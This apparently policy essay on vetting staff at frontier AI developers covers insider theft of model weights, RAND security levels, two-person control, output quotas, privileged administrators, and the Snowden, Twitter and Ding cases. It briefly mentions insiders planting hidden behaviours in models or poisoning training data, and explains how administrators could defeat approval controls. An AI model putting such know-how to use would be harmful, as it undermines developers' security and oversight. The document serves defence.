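| Querying the model | Evaluators, product teams, most other staff | Get dangerous help from a version without safeguards | Only for some evaluators |

People who copy the weights are the simplest case. They include the engineers who keep a training run going, since training software regularly saves a full copy of the weights in case the run crashes. One of these engineers could steal the model without help, and the theft could not be undone. A government check could reveal foreign ties that the employer would miss.

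People who run code alongside the weights can read them through that code, even if they don't have permission to open the file. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight. An engineer could call it repeatedly until he had every weight in the model. He could also extract the weights with code that scores the model against any measure of error he chooses.

A restricted interface avoids this by offering only a few operations. RAND suggests two for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). One runs an input through the model and returns the results from its final layer. The other works backwards from the corrections needed at the final layer to those for the input. If the security team has tested the interface and found it hard to abuse, the employer's own checks should be enough for the researchers who use it.

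Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, are harder to classify. RAND noted in 2024 that popular interpretability and debugging software gives its users full access to the weights. A researcher who uses such software can copy the model even if copying isn't part of her job, so she should be vetted like the engineers who copy models as part of theirs. She wouldn't need government vetting if the company gave her a restricted tool that was good enough for her research.

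For research too varied for any restricted tool, RAND suggests an isolated room where engineers can do whatever they like with the weights, on computers with no network connection or working USB ports. The room protects the model only if nobody can carry a storage device out, and RAND expects that to become harder to ensure.

Someone who can only query a model could still collect its answers and train an imitation on them. Customers can do this too, so developers already have reason to limit and monitor the number of queries.

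Evaluators are the exception because some of them use versions of the model without safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls for testing dangerous capabilities on models that lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. If such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator could do grave harm without access to the weights. Logging the queries wouldn't stop the evaluator from using the answers. These evaluators should have some government vetting, although the review of foreign contacts that Just Security proposes for them would probably be enough.

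### RAND's limits on the number of people

RAND's 2024 report recommended that developers keep weights in a few centrally managed places and sharply reduce the number of people who can get at them. At WSL2, everyone on the relevant development team could have access. WSL3, the first level meant to stop insiders, has three numerical limits:

- 20 people could make copies of the weights.
- 50 people could work with them directly on an isolated network.
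- 100 people could run any code they liked beside the weights, with a limit on how much data came out.

If no one belonged to two groups, that would be 170 people. None of them would have permanent access. A full copy would need approval from several people each time, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that they can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number to something like the low tens. Others thought such a reduction was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND responded that better interfaces would make the choice easier, since people who work through a restricted tool don't need full access. This seems right, and it means a company can shrink its vetted group by building better tools as well as by removing people's access.

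### What developers have published since

No frontier developer appears to have published the number of its employees who can access its weights. The closest available figure is Anthropic's total headcount, which VentureBeat reported as roughly 300 in late 2023. At that size, RAND's limit of 100 people running code would have allowed about a third of the company to do so. At a developer with several thousand staff, it would allow a much smaller share.

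Developers do publish rules about access, though the rules are mostly vague. The AI evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' safety policies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes what they say about securing weights:

- Meta would limit access to a "core research team" for high-risk models and to "a small number of experts" for critical-risk ones.
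- Microsoft limits access to the weights of its most capable high-risk models to core research, safety and security teams.
- NVIDIA would initially restrict the weights of a model with frontier capabilities to "essential personnel".
- Amazon requires engineers and data scientists to belong to the right permission group and to log in with a hardware security token.
- Cohere gives staff access only when they need it, with tighter rules for unreleased weights.

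A "core research team" could have 15 members or 300. None of the rules METR quotes specifies a number of people or requires background checks for those with access.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels, which makes its policy easier to assess. The policy recommends level 2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and level 3 for models that have substantially sped up AI development. But RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Google DeepMind may well protect its weights better than its policy requires, but someone relying on the policy alone couldn't assume that it has strong controls on its own staff.

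OpenAI's policy requires "Access Management", among other practices, for models with high-risk capabilities. In October 2023 the company said that it distributed the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models only to Microsoft. Neither statement indicates how many people at the two companies could use the weights.

Anthropic has published more detail. In October 2024 it set out non-binding plans to end permanent high-level access to weights (Anthropic 2026, policy version history). An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get an employee's approval. Access would be temporary and as narrow as possible, and researchers would get tools that don't expose the weights directly. These plans closely follow RAND's advice. Anthropic said that many of its planned security measures were already in place, but did not say which.

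Practice may lag behind the published rules. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, said in the talk *Security* that developers still sometimes stored weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out even at WSL2. Her personal estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though they may have improved since then.

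California may eventually force more disclosure. Its law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". A developer could comply by describing its protections in general terms, but regulators would learn much more if it also had to report how many people have each kind of access.

### Anthropic's dividing line between insiders

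Anthropic's policy has treated employees with access to model weights differently from other employees. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for models above certain danger thresholds, is meant to make weights highly secure against most attackers, including the company's own employees. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed this goal in version 2.2 of the policy. It promised "robust controls" against basic insider risk but left "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" outside the standard's scope.

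The policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision.

The change matters for vetting because a developer that doesn't promise to stop the people who use its weights can't easily claim that its controls make vetting them unnecessary. Anthropic may still have had good controls on these people, since its 2024 plans for temporary access and approval by colleagues were aimed at them.

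Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target it, including through compromised insiders, on the grounds that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't significantly increase those programmes' ability to do harm. This reasoning is less convincing for insiders in general, because a disgruntled employee could post the weights online, where people with far fewer resources than a state could use them.

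The wording also led to a public argument about cloud companies. Anthropic's models run in other firms' data centres, and some of those firms' staff and executives can presumably reach machines that process the weights. A critic argued that, under a literal reading, these people were sophisticated insiders and Anthropic had given up on protecting the weights from them. Someone at Anthropic replied that he took the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that the company was well protected against partners' staff who had only physical access. The critic doubted that it was. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the security arrangements, but it shows that a phrase like "access to systems" can easily cover more people than intended. A vetting law would need to specify whether access means permission to use the weights or the practical ability to reach them.

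Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect that May. Anthropic's summaries of version 3.0 and the next three updates don't mention insiders or weight access, so they don't show whether the exclusion still applies.

### Could technical limits replace vetting?

If no employee can take the weights alone, a developer might reasonably ask why a government should vet any of them. Two technical measures support this argument: two-person control and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The usual objection, that two people can collude or be coerced, is a good argument against relying on two-person control but a weak one against relying on output limits.

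An example quota from RAND would let each approved researcher take one gigabyte of results a month out of a secure environment. A thief wouldn't need the whole model, because he could store each weight less precisely or take only some of the weights. RAND advises developers to assume that a tenth of the model's size, or preferably less, would be enough. One researcher using his whole quota for theft would need just over eight years to take a tenth of a one-terabyte model, and two would need about four. The model would be long out of date by then. All 50 account holders in RAND's example could do it in two months, but it is hard to imagine 50 people conspiring.

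The result depends on how much of the file would have to be stolen. If a fiftieth were enough, two dishonest researchers could finish in ten months. Even so, a strict output limit would do more to stop them than any background investigation.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others said they were ineffective and would badly disrupt it. One difficulty is that a commercial model has to send out a lot of data. At about four characters per token, a hypothetical service that produced 100 billion tokens a day would send out around 400 gigabytes daily. For WSL4, RAND suggests that each protected system should send out no more than about 5 percent of the model's size in a year, or 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. Under that limit, the service would need almost 3,000 separately limited systems, and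 a thief who could collect data from several of them would get more than any one limit allows. Output limits are therefore much easier to apply to research systems than to those that serve customers.

The limits in RAND's report, which deals only with the theft of weights, also do nothing to prevent sabotage. A researcher can plant a hidden behaviour in a model without taking anything out. Code review by a colleague and testing of the finished model would help, but a subtle change might get past both. Researchers who work on training and can alter an important model may therefore need vetting even if they could never steal it.

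Two-person control is weaker against theft, but it still reduces what vetting can add. Take the earlier example of 100 engineers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a foreign agent, and suppose that vetting would catch half of the agents. If each engineer could copy the weights alone, vetting would cut the chance that at least one is an agent from about 10 percent to 5 percent. If copying took two people, vetting would cut the chance that at least two are agents from about 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. In this example, requiring a second person's approval lowers the risk far more than vetting does.

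But a foreign intelligence service can deliberately recruit two people on the same team. Once it has recruited one engineer, it can ask him which colleagues are in debt or angry with their manager. RAND's experts thought the most capable states would have a better than 80 percent chance of success if they tried to bribe someone at an arbitrary target or win their cooperation. If a second attempt had the same odds, independent of the first, such a state would succeed with both people more than 64 percent of the time. The experts' scores are rough averages rather than measurements, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Still, the scores suggest that the 0.5 percent figure is much too low when the attacker is a determined state.

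Vetting could make it harder to recruit a pair, because investigators could identify engineers with hidden debts or undisclosed foreign contacts before a recruiter does. It helps less with coercion. An engineer with a spotless record might hand over the weights if someone threatened her parents. An investigator could discover that she has family within reach of a hostile government, but developers would lose many good researchers if they excluded everyone in that position. For WSL5, RAND recommends security guards and counterintelligence support to protect the people who handle sensitive material, which would probably help her more than another background check.

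RAND recommends both technical limits and vetting. At WSL3, it recommends background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. At WSL4, people with direct access would come under a program comparable to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. WSL4 also includes some technical protection against two people working together. Two people could not physically reach the protected machines without further approval, nor could one person alone, and changes to the code that controls access would wait at least 24 hours to give other staff time to spot malicious ones.

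Speed is another reason to use both. Thiergart, like Harris and Harris's sources, considers US clearances too slow. A company could let a new researcher work through a restricted interface while the government investigates her, and give her wider access only if she passes. She could start work immediately, so a slow investigation would do much less damage.

Hardware that keeps the weights inside a sealed device would do more than any other technology to reduce the need for vetting. Staff could use or fine-tune the model, but no person or group could read the weights out. In 2024 RAND knew of no working version. If a developer built one, most of the people who use its weights would no longer need vetting to prevent theft. The developer would still have to vet the people who can alter a model before it goes into the device, and the much smaller number who design the device's limits or can change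 them.

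## Do administrators and security staff come first?

Governments should vet the people who maintain a frontier developer's computers and guard its secrets before they vet most researchers, even if those people never use model weights in their work. Privileged administrators, who can change systems, permissions, keys or logs, may be able to grant new permissions, take over a colleague's account or read the weights directly from the machine that holds them. A list of approved weight users would miss these routes because it records only the permissions the company has granted.

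A company could find these people by listing everyone who has permission to copy the weights, then adding anyone who could change those permissions, take over a listed person's account or control a machine that stores the weights. It would repeat this for each person added, since somebody also controls the administrators' accounts, until it found nobody new. A company that had approved 20 people to copy its weights might find that 50 or 60 could do so.

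### Six privileged posts

| Post | What one holder could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Join an approved group, or reset a colleague's login and act in their name | A second person approves each change |
| Encryption keys | Make any stolen copy or backup readable, or destroy the keys | Split keys, kept in protected hardware |
| Cluster operations (running the linked machines that train and serve models) | Read weights from memory, copy disks, ruin a training run | Confidential computing, limits on outgoing data |
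| Build and code signing (preparing software and marking it as approved) | Slip altered code into programs that run beside the weights | Independent code review, two signers |
| Firmware (the built-in software that starts a chip or other device) | Disable protections at a level that ordinary monitoring may miss | Signature checks built into the chip, testing of samples |
| Monitoring and insider investigations | Ignore or delete alerts, warn a suspect | Logs that another team holds, outside review |

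Identity administrators are especially dangerous because they may be able to defeat two-person control. If copying the weights requires two approvals, an administrator who can reset logins could take over two colleagues' accounts and give both approvals herself. The log would still show approvals from two people. To prevent this, the company could tie each approval to a physical security key and have a different team issue replacements.

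Someone who manages encryption keys may have no way to copy the model weights, but could sell the keys to a thief who has the encrypted weights. In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, Schneier recalls John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption keys to the Soviet Union. A key manager could also destroy the only copies of the keys, which would make every encrypted copy of the model useless.

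Code signers gain power as a company restricts everyone else. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) would put protected weights in Weight Enclaves, isolated systems that run only tested and signed code. It would also ban interactive coding there, so a researcher couldn't improvise a way to copy the model. He would first have to get his code tested and signed, which makes the people who run those steps more attractive targets for recruitment.

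### The case for starting with this group

In the earlier example of 100 engineers, two-person control left about a 0.5 percent chance that at least two were foreign agents and could copy the weights together. If there are also ten administrators who could each bypass the second approval, and each is as likely as an engineer to be an agent, the chance that at least one of them is an agent is about 1 percent, twice the risk from all the engineers.

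If vetting caught half of all agents, vetting the ten administrators would remove about 0.5 percentage points of risk, and vetting the 100 engineers would remove about 0.35. Vetting one administrator would therefore remove about 14 times as much risk as vetting one engineer.

That advantage depends on two-person control working well. If a recruited engineer could bring in a partner 80 percent of the time, investigating an administrator would be worth only about a third more than investigating an engineer. The administrators would still come first, but the company would have a much stronger reason to investigate people further down the list.

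Administrators may also be able to erase the evidence of what they did. This matters most for sabotage, because a company can't undo changes it never discovers.

A case at Twitter shows how much private data staff at an ordinary company can access, though it only partly supports putting administrators first. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships for the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer, who helped keep the service running. According to *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, a 2019 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded both men to look up the private details of people who had criticised the Saudi government. These included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which could help to identify and locate someone.

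HuffPost reported that prosecutors accused Abouammo of improperly accessing three users' accounts and Alzabarah of accessing more than 6,000. Saudi law enforcement had already asked Twitter to disclose at least 33 of the accounts Alzabarah allegedly accessed, according to iTnews' *Ex-Twitter staffers charged with spying for Saudi Arabia*.

The manager may have had nearly as much access as the engineer and looked up fewer people. An appeals court opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2024) describes an internal tool called Profile Viewer, which let Abouammo search for users by name and see their confidential details. He had this access without being an administrator, so a rule that covered only technical staff would have missed him.

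The allegations against Alzabarah have not been tested in court. He left the United States the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and prosecutors believed he was in Saudi Arabia. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of wire fraud, money laundering and falsifying records, and acquitted him on five other wire fraud counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*.

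An appeals court upheld the former Twitter employee's convictions in December 2024 but threw out his three-and-a-half-year sentence (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case*, 2024). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). The Court did not rule on whether he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

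An investigation before hiring would probably have found nothing on Abouammo. He joined Twitter in 2013 and began looking up a Saudi critic's account shortly after a meeting in London in December 2014. A Saudi official later paid him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case note on a website for federal defence lawyers. Continuous vetting would have been more likely to detect the payment.

### Snowden had already passed

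Edward Snowden's case is the best-known reason not to rely on vetting administrators. In 2013 he gave the press classified documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Rappler reported that General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, described him as a system administrator with a Top Secret clearance and said that no red flags had revealed the theft.

Snowden's case shows how much a cleared administrator can take if other controls are weak. Government auditors later put the total at about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, taken between August 2012 and May 2013. This one failure is little evidence of how often vetting works, because nobody publishes a count of the would-be leakers it has kept out.

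Alexander announced a "two-man rule", under which an administrator could access or move key information only with another administrator present. He also said the agency would cut about 90 percent of its 1,000 administrators by automating their work, according to ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013) notes that a growing number of the 1,000 were contractors.

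The agency did much less than Alexander had announced. It adopted 40 security measures, and the auditors examined seven of them for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016):

| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrator access into tiers | Done |
| Count the administrators and withdraw access they didn't need | Done |
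| Two-person control in data centres and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not achieved |

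A 90 percent cut looks very unlikely, although FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news report on the same audit, gives the impression that the agency did cut its administrators. The agency took away some people's privileges in 2013 and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency didn't know how many it had before the leak, because it had tracked them in a spreadsheet that it no longer possessed. The published audit has the figures blacked out, so outsiders can't calculate the change.

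NSA managers told the auditors that their combined measures had significantly reduced the risk. But in 2018 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency still hadn't carried out plans for two-person control over data centres and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

Cost may be part of the explanation. Schneier estimates in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, and argues that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people. An AI developer could follow that advice by automating routine maintenance, but anyone who can change the automation would have the administrators' former access and would need vetting.

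A commercial developer should count its privileged users before it asks a government to investigate them. When the NSA lost count of its administrators, it could at least assume they held clearances. A developer that lost count would have unvetted people with the same kind of access.

### Can technology shrink the trusted group?

In an ordinary AI server, a host computer passes data to the accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations. An administrator who controls the host can generally read that data. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data secret from the people who operate the machine. In the version that Thiergart and colleagues want for Weight Enclaves, it would work like this:

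1. The accelerator proves that it is a genuine chip running authorised firmware, using an identity key that the manufacturer built into it.
2. The system that supplies the weights checks this proof and sends them in encrypted form.
3. The accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, then decrypts the weights inside the chip.
4. It runs only signed code.
5. It encrypts any results before it lets the host read that memory again.

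A cluster administrator could still switch the machine off or interrupt a training run, but he couldn't read the weights even with full control of the host.

Chips on sale in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft, couldn't do all of this. In NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's processor, so the host still has to be partly trustworthy. Commercial products also aren't designed to resist physical attacks by someone who can open the machine.

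Someone could also leak the weights by running permitted operations in a particular order, even if each operation is harmless by itself. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses this by having firmware check the order of operations, and it excludes the host's processor from the trusted system. A developer could instead run only larger blocks of code that it has verified can't leak data, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but the software might be harder to build.

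Chip makers need years to add features like these, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Until such accelerators are available, cluster administrators should stay in the vetted group.

Confidential computing also adds people to the trusted group. The accelerator would accept any firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature, and malicious firmware could turn off all the other protections. The people who write and sign the manufacturer's firmware work for the chip maker, so a vetting law that covered only AI developers would miss them. At the developer, the people who sign code for the accelerators and decide which firmware versions to accept would also become more important to vet.

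This is probably still a good trade. A cluster needs many people to keep it running around the clock, while a few signers could do their work in pairs. But a dishonest signer could expose every machine, while a dishonest administrator could expose only the machines he runs, so the signers would need deeper vetting than the administrators they replaced.

A company can already split an encryption key into, say, five shares and require any three to rebuild it. One or two dishonest holders would learn nothing useful, and the company could lose two shares without losing access to the model. Anyone who controls an ordinary computer on which the key is rebuilt can copy it, so the shares should be combined only inside protected hardware. Rotating the people who give approvals would also make it harder for an outsider to recruit the right group in advance.

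Independent logs make it harder for an administrator to act without anyone knowing, but they do less to reduce the need for vetting. They are more useful against sabotage than against theft. The company immediately sends each log entry to a system that the administrators can't change, and links it mathematically to the previous entry, so that deleting or altering one leaves a visible break. An administrator could still stop the entries from being sent, but the interruption should trigger an alarm.

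### Who should vet and watch the insider-risk team?

The insider-risk team monitors staff and investigates those who may be stealing or sabotaging the company's models. A foreign intelligence service that recruited a member of this team could learn which behaviour triggers an alert and have warnings about its other recruits ignored. It might also see employees' background disclosures, which would help it choose whom to bribe or threaten next.

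A government should vet this team directly. If the company did it, the team would be investigating its own members, or managers would be judging people they had hired. The head of security needs the same investigation, because someone in that job can usually overrule everyone else on the team.

After hiring, no single person should be able to close a case. Thiergart and colleagues propose involving information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security staff in the insider-threat programme, which would make it harder for any one of them to bury a complaint. But they would also let the chief security officer certify the company's own secure sites, and acknowledge that this may not provide meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies when a security chief reviews the work of their own investigators.

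A better reviewer would be someone outside his chain of command, such as an internal auditor who reports to the board. The auditor would see every search the team runs and every case it closes, in a log the team can't edit. She wouldn't need access to the weights or the power to change anyone's permissions, so her post would add little risk and she wouldn't need a reviewer of her own.

Regulators could provide a further check. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers tell regulators how they vet staff, what security violations have occurred and how many people have each level of access. It recommends keeping these reports confidential because the details could help a malicious insider. The security team would presumably compile most of the figures, so regulators should sometimes check them independently.

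## Can vetting protect what researchers know?

Vetting can protect some of what researchers know by making it harder for a foreign intelligence service to plant or recruit a researcher. It does much less to stop researchers from talking too freely, publishing too much or taking a job with a competitor. A developer would usually get more protection by limiting what each researcher can see, and could then reserve government vetting for the few who still see a great deal.

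The controls that restrain administrators work less well on researchers. A company can stop an administrator from copying the weights by withdrawing his permissions, but it can't take away a researcher's knowledge of a training method, which she keeps even after she resigns.

### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

A single insight usually exists in several forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe, which exists as code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads. A thief could copy the code, steal a document or get a developer to talk, so a company that blocked two of these routes would still be exposed to the third.

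Some insights are too large to pass on in conversation. A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and it is easier to protect because a thief would probably have to copy files, which leaves traces. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

Releasing a product also reveals some insights. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, could see that the approach worked, and vetting the developer's staff could not have hidden that. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the product, so its secrecy depends much more on the people who know it.

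This makes it harder to say which researchers hold a secret. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner estimates that only dozens of people need the key details of a breakthrough, but he accepts that more may know the general idea. If the insight is compact, the general idea could be most of its value. Vetting only the dozens would then protect the details but leave the general idea with people nobody had investigated.

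### What RAND's experts worried about

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but much of its evidence comes from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on which attacks were feasible and which defences worked. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared the ratings for attackers and defences, and used the gaps to decide where a security level was too weak or too strong. They also searched the literature and took comments on a draft.

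Most participants were security specialists. Three had expertise in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how a spy might operate than how much a restriction would slow a research team.

The study lists 44 ways to obtain an insight, in nine categories:

| Category | Number of routes | Example | Would vetting researchers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
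| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploit software that nobody has updated | No |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Trick someone into revealing a password | Hardly |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Break the login system | No |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Find a less secure copy | No |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Get restricted code out of a coding assistant | Hardly |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribe a researcher | Yes, against some routes |
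| Unexpected access to data or networks | 9 | Bug a meeting room | Only if a researcher places the device |
| Physical access to systems | 9 | Read a screen over someone's shoulder | Only against staff who remove equipment |
| Supply chain attacks | 4 | Set up a fake supplier | Not unless it also covers suppliers |

RAND supplied the categories and counts but not the last column. Thirty-eight of the routes come from its earlier work on model weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading someone's screen, poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets, learning from former employees, and elicitation. In elicitation, an agent steers a seemingly innocent conversation towards what he wants to know, and the other person may never realise it.

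Vetting could plausibly help against four of the seven human intelligence routes: bribery, extortion, seduction and placing a trained candidate in a job. An investigator might discover hidden debts, a partner with links to a foreign intelligence service or a gap in an invented career. A background investigation of researchers would do little about the other three, which are elicitation, former employees and pressure on the company itself, for example through an investment that initially looks harmless.

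But four out of 44 is a poor measure of vetting's value, because human intelligence was the experts' top concern and a researcher recruited as a spy can both steal a method and explain it.

They also considered a few routes feasible for even the least capable attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), compromised software suppliers and former employees. The route through former employees poses a problem for supporters of vetting, because an attacker needs no espionage skills to ask someone about their old job.

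It is hard to say by how much human routes outscored the others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments, which are bodies of information open only to named people who need them.

### When background checks enter RAND's levels

The five insight security levels add personnel measures gradually:

| Level | Main personnel measures |
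|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| ISL2 | Security training, formal exit procedures, protection for staff who report concerns |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires in relevant roles, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour, a confidentiality agreement for each compartment |
| ISL4 | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, monitoring of movements and communications, compulsory holidays and job rotation, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas |
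| ISL5 | Cleared staff "or an equivalent verification process" for specific insights, no remote work on insights, stricter travel limits, possibly housing on site |

Screening at ISL3 can use commercial or government services, so a developer could reach that level without any government vetting. The screened roles include security staff and researchers who work heavily with insights. But each insight level also includes, by default, RAND's measures for the matching weight level, so a company at ISL3 would be expected to run the background checks that RAND recommended in 2024 for all employees.

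ISL5 is the first insight level that clearly calls for clearances, but its wording is inconsistent. The phrase "or an equivalent verification process" suggests that a government could investigate people individually without granting a clearance. The detailed description is stricter, limiting access to people cleared under one country's system, such as cleared US persons, and ruling out routine sharing with foreign staff. A developer that followed the description would exclude even trustworthy foreign researchers from its most sensitive work. Individual investigation would be better, since so many AI researchers come from abroad.

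The travel and relationship rules at ISL4 are a good reason to involve a government earlier, because a government can check a researcher's disclosures against its own files. Lying to federal investigators can also be a crime, while lying on a company form usually risks only the researcher's job.

Vetting is less reliable against a planted candidate. A capable foreign service may train someone long before it chooses a target and help him build a strong, mostly genuine career. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that such people are hard to detect and that clearances are an imperfect defence. At ISL4, they rely mainly on compartments to limit what a planted employee could reach.

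The experts agreed that personnel security and compartments are important, and they agreed on most of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some participants from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

Measures that would hurt productivity or company culture were also very controversial. Both sides mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

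The value of vetting a researcher depends partly on how long secrets last. Some insights give a company an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor discovers the same thing, and an investigation that takes months would be a poor way to protect one of these. But vetting would also cover everything the researcher learns afterwards, so the case for it depends on the secrets she will see over several years.

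### Could vetting have stopped Linwei Ding?

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows what continuous vetting might and might not add. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret counts.

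Google hired Ding in May 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the indictment put his first upload of confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022, and the uploads continued until May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reported that the government identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets.

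Much of the material concerned chips and networking equipment, which fall outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights. It also covered the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train a model, and that software comes much closer to meeting the definition.

An investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing relevant, since prosecutors said the thefts began three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit Ding. Continuous vetting would have had more evidence to examine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding visited the start-up in China in late 2022, joined its investor meetings, founded his own Chinese company in 2023 and applied to a government-backed talent programme. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, and that he had an intern scan his Google badge while he was in China so that he would appear to be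 in the office.

Google had the badge records, and a government monitoring his foreign travel could have seen that he was abroad. Comparing the two would have exposed the deception. If staff had been required to declare outside jobs and foreign trips, investigators could have checked those declarations even before they suspected a theft.

A control based on nationality might have missed Ding. He became a permanent US resident in 2021, and the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

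Vetting also has an advantage over prosecution, because officials can remove someone's access without proving a crime. The evidence in Ding's case was too weak to convict him of espionage, but his two undisclosed positions at Chinese AI companies would have been a good reason to keep him away from confidential files. This lower standard of proof could also harm an innocent researcher with a legitimate foreign business, so a right of appeal would matter here too.

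Still, the simplest missing control was probably technical. Ding uploaded files to a personal account for almost a year. Google could have stopped him by blocking those uploads or investigating them promptly, without knowing anything about his plans or his contacts in China.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

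In October the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Talk, publication and new jobs

Vetting does little to prevent careless talk, which is partly a habit of the field. AI research grew out of universities, where people expect to discuss unpublished work, and researchers may not know which details their employer considers secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend security training starting at ISL2 and review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles at ISL4. A company can do both without involving a government.

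Job changes are a harder problem, especially in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most non-compete agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. California courts have refused to block people from taking a job merely because they would inevitably draw on a former employer's secrets. A researcher can therefore leave one developer and start similar work at a competitor almost immediately.

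A researcher who changes employers can't lawfully take files or use trade secrets, but he can use his general skills and experience. The line between those and trade secrets is often unclear. Suppose he spent six months discovering that a promising training method doesn't work. He could save his new employer those six months by advising against trying it, and his old employer might never find out.

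A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, illustrates another limit of vetting. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of stealing trade secrets about its Grok chatbot before a planned move to OpenAI. Even if the allegations are true, a search for links to foreign intelligence would not have helped, because OpenAI is an American company.

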